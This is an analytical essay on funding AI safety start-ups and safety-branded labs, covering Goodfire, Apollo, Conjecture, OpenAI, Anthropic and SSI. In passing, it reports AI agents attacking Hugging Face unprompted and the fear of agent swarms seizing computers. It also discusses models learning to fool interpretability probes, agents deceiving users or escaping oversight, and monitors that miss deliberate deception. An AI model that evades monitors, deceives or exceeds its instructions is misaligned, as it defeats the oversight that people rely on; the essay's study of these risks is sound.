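Goodfire, founded in 2024, raised $7 million in its first year and another $50 million in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Anthropic took part in the $50 million round. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* cites a report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according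 to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Eric Schmidt, who had invested in Anthropic's first round, also invested in this one, but the announcement doesn't mention Anthropic.

Goodfire's early product, Ember, let customers look inside a model and adjust its behaviour. The company now puts more effort into training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of a model trained on maths text written in pirate speech. Ordinary training improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools split the change that each piece of text would cause in the model into labelled parts, so a developer can keep the maths and reject the pirate speech. Just blocking the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but McGrath says other algorithms succeed.

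Goodfire has used a related method to halve the rate at which one model made things up. A probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, looked for invented statements, and training rewarded the model for avoiding them. A model trained this way can learn to fool the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a copy of the model that training couldn't alter. It found that the probe still worked on the trained model afterwards.

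Training a model with an interpretability tool may make that tool unreliable as an independent check on the model. McGrath suggests using methods that need few resources during training and different, more thorough ones for testing. He admits that this solution is hypothetical, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent ideas. If that assumption is wrong, the training tools and the tests could miss the same problem.

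The training methods may also speed up AI development. McGrath expects models to learn from fewer examples and show a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more ability from the same computing power. He says Goodfire isn't trying to build AI that improves itself and wants to speed up alignment because others are racing. But a more efficient way to train models is just as useful to a customer who is racing, and Goodfire has invited a few partners to order custom frontier models.

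### Apollo Research

Apollo Research began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lets a new group operate within its legal structure. On 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It said demand for its work had outgrown what a non-profit could easily serve.

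Donors had paid for Apollo's earlier research, and a careless conversion to a for-profit company could have given that research to investors for nothing. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company paid the non-profit that amount. Apollo had also said publicly since 2023 that it might make this change. Even so, funders of safety charities should consider that their grants may end up paying for the early work of a company.

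Apollo's researchers develop monitors for coding agents, the product team turns them into something customers can use, and customers' experience goes back to the researchers, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). The product, Watcher, looks for security problems and for agents that exceed their instructions. It also looks for deception and attempts to escape oversight, according to *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*.

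Customers already have the first two problems, while the last two are closer to the reason Apollo exists. Hobbhahn is betting that solving the common problems helps with the rare and dangerous ones, and he says nearly the whole case for safety products depends on this. It is plausible for the basic machinery, since any monitor has to collect an agent's actions and alert somebody in time. It is less certain for detection, because an agent that leaks a password by accident isn't trying to hide it. A monitor could catch every such leak and still miss an agent that is deliberately deceiving its users.

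### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture to work on alignment before they knew what it would sell. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) said that a company with products could grow quickly and choose investors who supported its mission. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried.

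Conjecture's founders kept most of the votes and full control of the board. They also said they didn't intend to push the frontier of what AI can do. In the discussion under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Leahy wrote that serious alignment work was "almost guaranteed" to produce ideas for making AI more capable. The company therefore kept its research and models private unless it had a reason to publish them.

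Conjecture began with interpretability and theories of how language models work. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool, but by then it was moving to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that works through a task in human-like steps that people can check. Leahy (2024) wrote in *Conjecture* that most of what the company had tried hadn't worked and that it was now "all in" on this idea. He also wrote that businesses wanted to buy this kind of AI because it would carry out ten simple tasks in order without a mistake. Conjecture had about 20 staff and its first large business customers.

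In 2023 two anonymous critics from the alignment field published a long attack on the company. They thought its research was poor and that it had grown to at least 22 people before finding a promising direction. They also said it had mostly failed to raise money from investors who cared about safety and had then turned to ordinary venture capital.

The critics' best argument was that if Conjecture found a product that sold, a rival could copy it using a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself, which would add to the AI race, or rent them from a frontier lab, which would help fund the race. The critics still thought Conjecture had done far less to speed up AI than OpenAI or Anthropic.

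Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak but called the critique a hit piece based on old plans and private discussions. It thought the critics should worry more about the labs openly trying to build superintelligence and the people in the safety community who had supported them. A researcher who defended Conjecture asked how the critics could know that its investors didn't care about safety. Another researcher replied that it is reasonable to assume a venture capital firm wants a profit, which seems right without evidence to the contrary.

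In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending. He joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of superintelligence. There is no public sign that Conjecture noticeably sped up AI, although it described itself as building "state of the art" language models. The founders' voting control meant investors couldn't overrule them, but it couldn't provide the money or research results they needed.

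### How customers and investors change a safety company

A safety company can drift into capability work through small changes to what it already sells. An evaluation, for example, consists of a task and a way of scoring the result. If a lab lets a model attempt the task thousands of times and rewards high scores, the evaluation becomes a training environment like those Mechanize sells. Hobbhahn expects labs to ask safety evaluators for such environments and to pay more for them. A monitor that records an agent's mistakes can also help the agent's developer build a more capable one.

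Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways" and worries that he could talk himself into it. A founder can always argue that capability work will pay for more safety researchers, or that the team will learn to build better monitors by building any monitor. Both arguments may be right, but the founder judging them also benefits from the sale.

Investors add to the pressure because they need large returns. An investor who bought shares at Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation and hopes to make ten times their money needs the company to be worth $12.5 billion, or more if it issues new shares. If investors value such companies at ten times their yearly sales, Goodfire would need sales of $1.25 billion a year. A few labs might spend that much on a better way to train models but not on checking them for safety. The founders will feel this pressure even if no investor threatens them, because they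 will have to show growing sales whenever they need more money.

Founders have tried several protections:

- Public benefit status lets directors weigh the company's purpose against profit. Apollo has it, and Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* lists Goodfire as having it too. But it doesn't tell directors how much weight to give safety, and Anthropic has the same status.
- Extra votes let founders overrule investors. Conjecture's founders held most of the votes, and the founders of Luthien, another safety start-up, have shares with seven times the usual voting power. This helps only while the founders themselves resist the temptation.
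- Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. When the board grows to six, two seats will be reserved.
- Goodfire says it chooses its partners selectively. However, it says it looks for teams building high-stakes or frontier systems, which doesn't rule out a lab that mainly wants more capable models.

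Apollo's arrangement is the most specific of these, but the other directors can outvote its mission directors two to one at either board size. Kokotajlo can ask awkward questions and resign publicly, as long as he learns of a decision in time. A right to veto named activities, such as selling training environments, would protect the mission better. Luthien's charter allows a similar director, but when the company described the arrangement, it had postponed the appointment without setting a deadline.

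Charitable money can also protect work that has no customers. Apollo still uses it for its policy work and some of its research. This makes those projects less dependent on sales, though the same managers decide which staff work on them.

### Applying the three rules

A small investor in a safety start-up should expect little influence over AI labs. At Goodfire's last valuation, $5 million would buy 0.4 per cent of the company, and Goodfire has no vote at any frontier lab. It can influence a lab only if the lab uses its tools and acts on the results. Even a lab that invests in Goodfire may not gain much control over it, since Anthropic bought shares and Goodfire is now due to help OpenAI debug its training runs.

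Shares are harder to exit than grants, especially in a private company, where investors often can't sell until the company is bought or goes public. Conjecture changed its research direction within about a year of launching, after investors had already put in their money.

Hobbhahn suggests a more flexible arrangement, in which a funder pays for six months of exploration before the founders choose a legal form. The funder gets shares if they start a company, and the money counts as a donation if they start a charity. This keeps some options open, because the first payment doesn't push the founders towards selling something.

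How much a safety start-up speeds up AI as a side effect depends mostly on whether its product improves models. Suppose a new method makes the last stage of training 10 per cent more productive, this stage accounts for a fifth of AI progress, and others would have found the method six months later. The method would then bring AI forward by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 years, or almost four days.

A monitor can speed up AI too, but less directly. Suppose it makes businesses confident enough to spend more on AI, raising AI companies' income, and therefore their research spending, by 1 per cent for a year. If progress rises half as fast as spending, and rival monitors would have had 80 per cent of the effect anyway, the monitor brings AI progress forward by about nine hours.

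Suppose either product, if it worked, would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of the benefit in the earlier example of a lab's precautions. If each lost month still adds 0.2 points of risk, the training method needs a 12 per cent chance of working to break even, while the monitor needs just over 1 per cent. Goodfire could reasonably reply that changing what models learn would reduce the danger far more than monitoring what they do. If its method cut the risk by 2 points, it would need only about a 1 per cent chance of working.

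An investor's money also has less effect if others would have supplied it anyway. Apollo's first funding round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than the company sought to raise. A safety funder who took part probably added little to the total, so its money did little good or harm. The funder could still have been useful by asking for better terms or by taking the place of an investor who would have pushed for faster growth.

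### The founders' best case

If AI agents do much of the world's work, businesses will want tools to supervise them. Hobbhahn notes that computer security is worth about 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market, and thinks AI safety could become a similarly large industry. He would like its leaders to be people who worry about catastrophe, because a company that cares only about profit will wait for customers to complain, and the worst failures may leave no customers alive to do so. Such companies might also arrive years too late if nobody creates the market first.

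Safety methods also have to be cheap and easy to buy, or few people will use them. Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe the "alignment tax". A lab in a close race is unlikely to adopt a method that adds a third to its costs. Research also has to be turned into a product, such as a monitor, before a bank can use it. One reader of Hobbhahn's post argued that the tax can even be negative, because a safer system is also more reliable and therefore worth more. Companies would then have a financial reason to pay for safety.

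This is a strong argument, but a tool that makes agents more valuable also speeds up AI. Whether the tool is worth building despite this depends on which failures it prevents. A monitor that stopped embarrassing mistakes but missed deliberate deception would be the worst outcome, because it would remove people's main reason for caution without removing the danger. Wei Dai's worry about solving only the problems that company leaders can see also applies here.

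It is also not yet clear how many customers want these products. Hobbhahn considered monitoring the most obvious candidate, but wrote in January that nobody had confirmed this in practice. Large funding rounds show what investors hope will sell, but customers renewing their contracts after a year would be better evidence of demand.

Another reader thought safety founders were too fussy and should first build whatever sells, then return to safety with more money and staff. Many successful start-ups do change direction, but by the time a start-up had enough money to return to safety, its employees, investors and customers would all have chosen it for its first product.

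### Questions to ask before investing

A funder can learn a good deal from a founder's answers to a few specific questions:

- Will the product make customers' models more capable, and which customers would you refuse? Goodfire's training methods make this an urgent question, and "selective" is too vague an answer.
- Which of your tools will you never use in training? Goodfire could name the ones it is keeping for independent tests.
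- How much of your engineers' time goes to dangers that customers haven't noticed yet? At Apollo, this would mean comparing the work on deception with the work on leaked passwords.
- Who pays for research that doesn't sell? Apollo still has some charitable funding for this.
- What can your mission director block, and what will they hear about in advance? Apollo's can be outvoted, and Luthien had put off appointing one.
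- What will you do if investors who care about safety turn you down? According to its critics, Conjecture went to ordinary venture capital firms.
- Could a rival with a stronger model copy your product, as Conjecture's critics warned?
- Would you raise the same amount without us? After an oversubscribed round like Apollo's, the honest answer is probably yes, and the funder should then ask for something other investors wouldn't, such as a veto on selling training environments.

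## New labs founded on a promise of safety

Supporting a new frontier lab is a bigger bet than supporting a start-up that sells monitoring software, which can fail without doing much harm. It is also closer to the safety community's early support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known new lab is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose founders promise to put safety ahead of short-term profit. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises, so there is already some evidence about how long such promises last.

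### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity that would develop AI for everyone's benefit and didn't need to earn anyone a return. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes the lab as a response to the danger of letting profit shape a technology that OpenAI's founders thought could lead to human extinction. But a charity can't sell shares, and OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted.

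In 2019 OpenAI created a limited-profit company under its charity's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. The charity would get any profit beyond that.

When OpenAI later wanted to give investors ordinary shares, its first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because both states' laws protect charitable assets. OpenAI revised the plan, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object.

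The business became OpenAI Group Public Benefit Corporation, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the limit on investors' profits disappeared. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. In return, the two states secured several protections:

- The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.
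- When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is among the terms published by the California Attorney General (2025).
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who don't sit on the company's board.
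- OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in how it is governed.

Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, counted 20 such concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but said the restructuring still contradicted OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the OpenAI foundation's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees resisted, and they could do the same if the directors blocked a release. The foundation also gets richer when the company does. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26 per cent stake would be worth about $220 billion.

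Still, the directors' duty to put safety first is more specific now than it was in 2015. OpenAI dropped its promises about money when it needed more funding. It made firmer promises about safety when public officials could otherwise have taken it to court, a power they had because the founders had started it as a charity. A supporter of a new lab should therefore ask who outside the lab could enforce its promises.

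### Anthropic and the frontier

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise that it never published. Several people who talked to Dario Amodei in the company's early years came away thinking that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. One of them, the writer Gwern Branwen, recalled understanding from a conversation in late 2022 that Anthropic would build the most advanced models it could for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another company to raise the standard first.

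Anthropic's early conduct fitted its promise of safety. It had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and held Claude back until 2023. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on many common tests.

Defenders replied that no written promise existed, and that Anthropic had always said it needed frontier models for its research. Both sides may be describing the same conversations honestly, because a sympathetic listener can remember a founder's current intention as a commitment. If the founder later changes course, the listener may already have given money or advised friends to apply for jobs. A brief written statement in 2021 of what Anthropic was committing to would have settled most of this argument.

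Amodei (2026) now defends working at the front of the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes good practices attractive to its competitors. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

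Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the formula qB − ac, leading the field would raise both the chance of influence (q) and the speed-up (a), so it helps only if qB rises more than ac. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. In his view, Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low, so getting rivals to copy it isn't worth encouraging them to race. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

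### The trust and the scaling policy

Anthropic has also bound itself in writing. Its founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters, which protects the company from outside shareholders. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects most of the directors, can protect it from the founders.

It is harder to tell whether the trustees would do so. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics complained that it didn't say how large the majority had to be. If the trustees depend on the company's leaders for information, they would also share the main weakness of OpenAI's old board.

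No public dispute has yet tested the trust. It might work well, and the lack of public disputes may only mean that the leaders and trustees agree. Better evidence that it works would be if the trustees chose a director against the leaders' wishes, or if the leaders changed a decision because the trustees objected.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its precautions. The third version, published in 2026, replaced that general promise with narrower ones, such as delaying in some circumstances if Anthropic is in the lead. It also separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

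The argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops, less careful ones will set the pace. This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and got credit for it. Anthropic dropped the general promise less than three years later, before it had forced a long pause. Supporters who valued Anthropic mainly for that promise got much less than they expected.

### Slowing down from the front

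In September 2026 Amodei moved in the other direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet.

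Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, agreed limits on the pace of AI within democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much. Paul Christiano made a similar argument about early speed-ups. If both are right, the month by which the safety community may have sped up AI in 2017 did less harm than a one-month speed-up would do now.

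In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised an obvious objection to the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A company in that position gains if everybody slows down together, because it keeps its lead. Karpf didn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

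On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

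As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small because smaller experiments continue while the big training run waits. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

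| Step | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before research use | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait before research use | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all office work |

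Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more able than any person. They found that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Research slows only a little during each wait because the company can keep using its previous AI model, which is almost as good.

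In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If each day of waiting keeps gaining about two days, as in the 60-day case, companies would have to wait about six months after every new model to gain one year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) uses a simpler calculation, in which six waits of 14 days gain 84 days if six more generations of models remain before people can no longer stop AI. He thinks this is hopelessly inadequate for a company that might be on course to destroy the world.

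A delay of 2 to 3 days is about as long as the 2.3 days by which, on the main estimate, the money from Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant sped up AI. Using the invented figure of 0.2 points of risk per month, that delay would reduce risk by less than 0.02 points, and a delay of 37 days would reduce it by about 0.24. If the six weeks also produce much better protection against theft, a rival will be less likely to steal Anthropic's best model, which could matter far more than a two-day delay.

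The delay is also evidence about Anthropic's leaders. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, unless other news outweighed it.

One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the announcement was safety-washing, since Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to use the time and computing power for later stages of training. Another reader thought a fake pause would be foolish because somebody inside the company would expose it. Outsiders can't settle this, but METR, whose staff already work inside Anthropic, may be able to check the training schedule.

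### Whether one lab should stop alone

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible. Häggström wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop without waiting for anyone else and to tell the public why. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

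A defender of Anthropic, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, supposed that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

This calculation leaves out the chance that stopping might persuade others to stop, and the chance that Anthropic continues but doesn't win the race. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. If Anthropic is certain to win, it should stop only if it has at least a 57 per cent chance of persuading the others to stop too. If it has only a one-in-three chance of winning, continuing gives a 67 per cent chance of a good outcome, so a 19 per cent chance of persuading the others is enough to make stopping the better choice.

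The argument for staying in the race is strongest for a lab that expects to win. This should worry people considering a new lab, because a newcomer has a small chance of winning, and if it relies on this argument, it has to race hard to make the argument true.

### Which promises lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the parts of their promises that didn't stop them growing. They still employ safety researchers, publish some of the risks and let outsiders examine their models. They gave up or narrowed the parts that would have limited how much money they raised or how fast they trained models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they had seen this happen there, which makes it less likely that choosing more worried founders solves the problem.

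Two companies are a small sample, and they aren't independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Nor can we tell from their history what the industry would look like without them. Altman promised embedded evaluators within days of Amodei, which is the kind of imitation a race to the top should produce, though OpenAI's terms turned out to be narrower. Someone who thinks other people would have led the field anyway can prefer a company that weakened its promises to one that never made any.

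Changing a promise is sometimes justified. Amodei called for a slowdown after new evidence about how fast AI was improving, and a rule written in 2021 might have forced him to ignore that evidence. But supporters can't tell in advance whether a founder who is free to change a promise will become more careful or less. They should give a founding promise some weight for its first two or three years, and much less after the lab starts raising billions of dollars.

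### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who had helped to dismiss Altman, left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor and former Apple executive, and Daniel Levy, a researcher from OpenAI. In their launch statement, they said that safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product, and that it would be free of distracting product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. They would work on safety and capabilities together, as engineering problems, and planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead so that they could "scale in peace".

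Sutskever told Bloomberg at the time that he meant safety as in nuclear safety, as opposed to keeping offensive content off a website. He didn't explain how anyone would know that safety was ahead. SSI was set up as an ordinary for-profit company, as Reuters reported in 2024, with neither a controlling charity nor a trust like Anthropic's. The founders' promise therefore depended mostly on their own intentions and their investors' patience.

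By 2025, investors had made SSI one of the world's most highly valued AI start-ups, although it had no revenue, product or published research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026).

| Date | Money raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | About $5 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed sum from Nvidia, reportedly about $5 billion | Reports still gave $32 billion |

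Gross, who had been chief executive, left in the summer of 2025 to join Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever took over, and SSI turned down Meta's offer to buy the whole company. This tested the founders' intentions. Sutskever refused a very large sum to keep SSI independent, while Gross joined a competitor that had made no such promise of safety.

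The chipmaker Nvidia announced its investment in SSI on 27 July 2026. SSI said the money would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months and that its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's newest ones (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). Nvidia decided to invest after SSI gave it rare access to its secret research.

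Nvidia probably judged well whether the research would work on a larger scale, but it had less reason to ask whether scaling it up was a good idea. Nvidia sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that SSI will spend much of the investment on them.

SSI's promise to release nothing before superintelligence then came under pressure. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said SSI planned to launch its first model that month. A partner at another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just tried the most important model of the year, but didn't name the model. Globes reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI doesn't appear to have released the model by early December.

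Sutskever had already become less firm about the original plan. In a November 2025 interview, he said there was value in letting people see powerful AI and get used to it gradually. This is a respectable safety argument, and OpenAI has long defended its own releases in the same way. But releasing AI gradually would also please SSI's investors, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

The rumoured model could also be harder to evaluate. According to Globes, experts think it can keep learning by changing its own weights as it reads, while today's models stay fixed after training. Some of them expect it to be safer, because SSI seems to have stopped such a model from losing its restraints as it learns. Others doubt that SSI has built a safer model. Evaluators usually test a fixed copy. If a model changes after the test, a good result in January may be weak evidence about the version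 in use in March, so evaluators would have to monitor it continually.

### Talent, approval and silence

A $30 million grant, the size of Open Philanthropy's to OpenAI, would hardly matter to SSI. That sum would buy less than 0.1 per cent of the company at a valuation of $32 billion, and is only about 0.4 per cent of the more than $7 billion SSI has raised. People in the safety community can still affect SSI by working there, expressing approval or withholding criticism.

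Talent is the largest of these. SSI has just over 50 employees, so one more is almost 2 per cent of the staff. Suppose SSI accounts for 5 per cent of the field's progress, the new employee stays for two years, and half of their work would have happened without them. They would bring AI forward by

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 years = 0.001 years, or about nine hours

But suppose the employee is as productive as ten ordinary colleagues, and SSI's new method drives half of the field's progress. The employee would then speed up the field by 0.1 years, or about five weeks. At 0.2 points of risk per lost month, that adds about 0.24 points, which is more than most researchers could hope to remove. A brilliant researcher who believes in SSI's approach should worry most about acceleration, because the harm grows with the approach's success.

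In a company of 50 people, a safety researcher may also have influence. They could know about every large training run and speak to Sutskever directly. They are more likely to learn about a decision in time than a researcher at a company with thousands of staff. But Sutskever leads the company and has no charity or trust above him, so the researcher needs to persuade him. Sutskever's vote against Altman gives some hope, though he reversed his position within days.

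Leaving SSI is easy, but it doesn't easily reverse the effects of having worked there. Gross left and SSI went on without him. Employees can also take what they learned to their next employer, which may have no interest in safety, so anyone who joins should expect some of their work to end up outside SSI.

Approval matters more than money to a lab that has published nothing, because engineers deciding whether to join have little else to judge it by. The launch of Sutskever's lab in June 2024 got a mixed reception. Some people were glad that a scientist of his ability would work only on safe superintelligence. On the safety community's forums, people commonly complained that every safety-minded lab had made the same promise, and that this was the second group to leave OpenAI for the reason Anthropic's founders had given.

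The complaint is a good reason to discount SSI's promise, though it doesn't prove that SSI will break it. SSI did differ from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic at first, because it had no customers. If SSI now sells a model, most of that difference will disappear. People who approved of SSI because it would have no products should then say publicly that their reason no longer holds.

Staying silent is the easiest way to support a lab without noticing. Researchers may say nothing about SSI because they respect Sutskever, have friends there, or lack enough information to criticise it fairly. These reasons are understandable, but a newcomer may take the silence for agreement. The habit is easy to break early on but gets harder as more of their friends join the company.

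They don't need inside knowledge to ask SSI what it would count as evidence that safety was ahead of capabilities, who could stop a training run, and what it would do if a rival were three months from superintelligence. Secrecy doesn't justify refusing all outside scrutiny, because SSI showed its research to Nvidia when it wanted computing power. It could show the same research to an independent evaluator.

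### Arguments about a further lab

Sutskever's best argument for SSI is scientific. He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do to tasks that differ from their training, and that making the models larger won't fix this. Poor generalisation is also a safety problem, because a model may behave well in every test and badly in a situation nobody tested. If the leading companies are improving a kind of AI that can't be made safe, somebody should be looking for a different kind. A company that earns billions from its present models has less reason to look for one.

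A lab with no customers can also stop more easily. Anthropic would disappoint its shareholders and millions of users if it shut down its models tomorrow, whereas SSI could cancel a training run without anyone outside the company noticing. Sutskever could also raise billions of dollars without the safety community's permission, so refusing to work with him may just leave SSI with fewer people who care about preventing catastrophe.

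The first argument against founding another lab is that it makes coordination harder. Amodei's plan needs the frontier companies to agree on a pace. If five companies each have an 80 per cent chance of accepting an agreement, and it works only if all of them accept, the chance of success is 33 per cent. With a sixth company it falls to 26 per cent. Real companies influence one another, so this calculation is rough, but one more lab gives every other lab another rival to cite as a reason for not slowing down.

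A new method could make coordination even harder. Globes suggests that SSI's approach would make language models more efficient and reduce the advantage of scale. That would benefit customers, but governments can limit dangerous AI partly because only a few companies can afford enough chips to train it. If SSI could do the same work with a tenth of the chips, many more groups could build such systems, and a promise by SSI wouldn't bind them.

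If SSI keeps to its original plan and releases nothing until it has superintelligence, the public and most safety researchers will learn whether its methods work only when a failure could be catastrophic. If it releases earlier models, it will have customers, competitors and quarterly sales like other labs. Embedded evaluators could avoid both problems by examining the research before there is a product and reporting on it without publishing the method. A researcher with an offer from SSI could make such evaluation a condition of joining, and would have far more bargaining power before accepting than afterwards.
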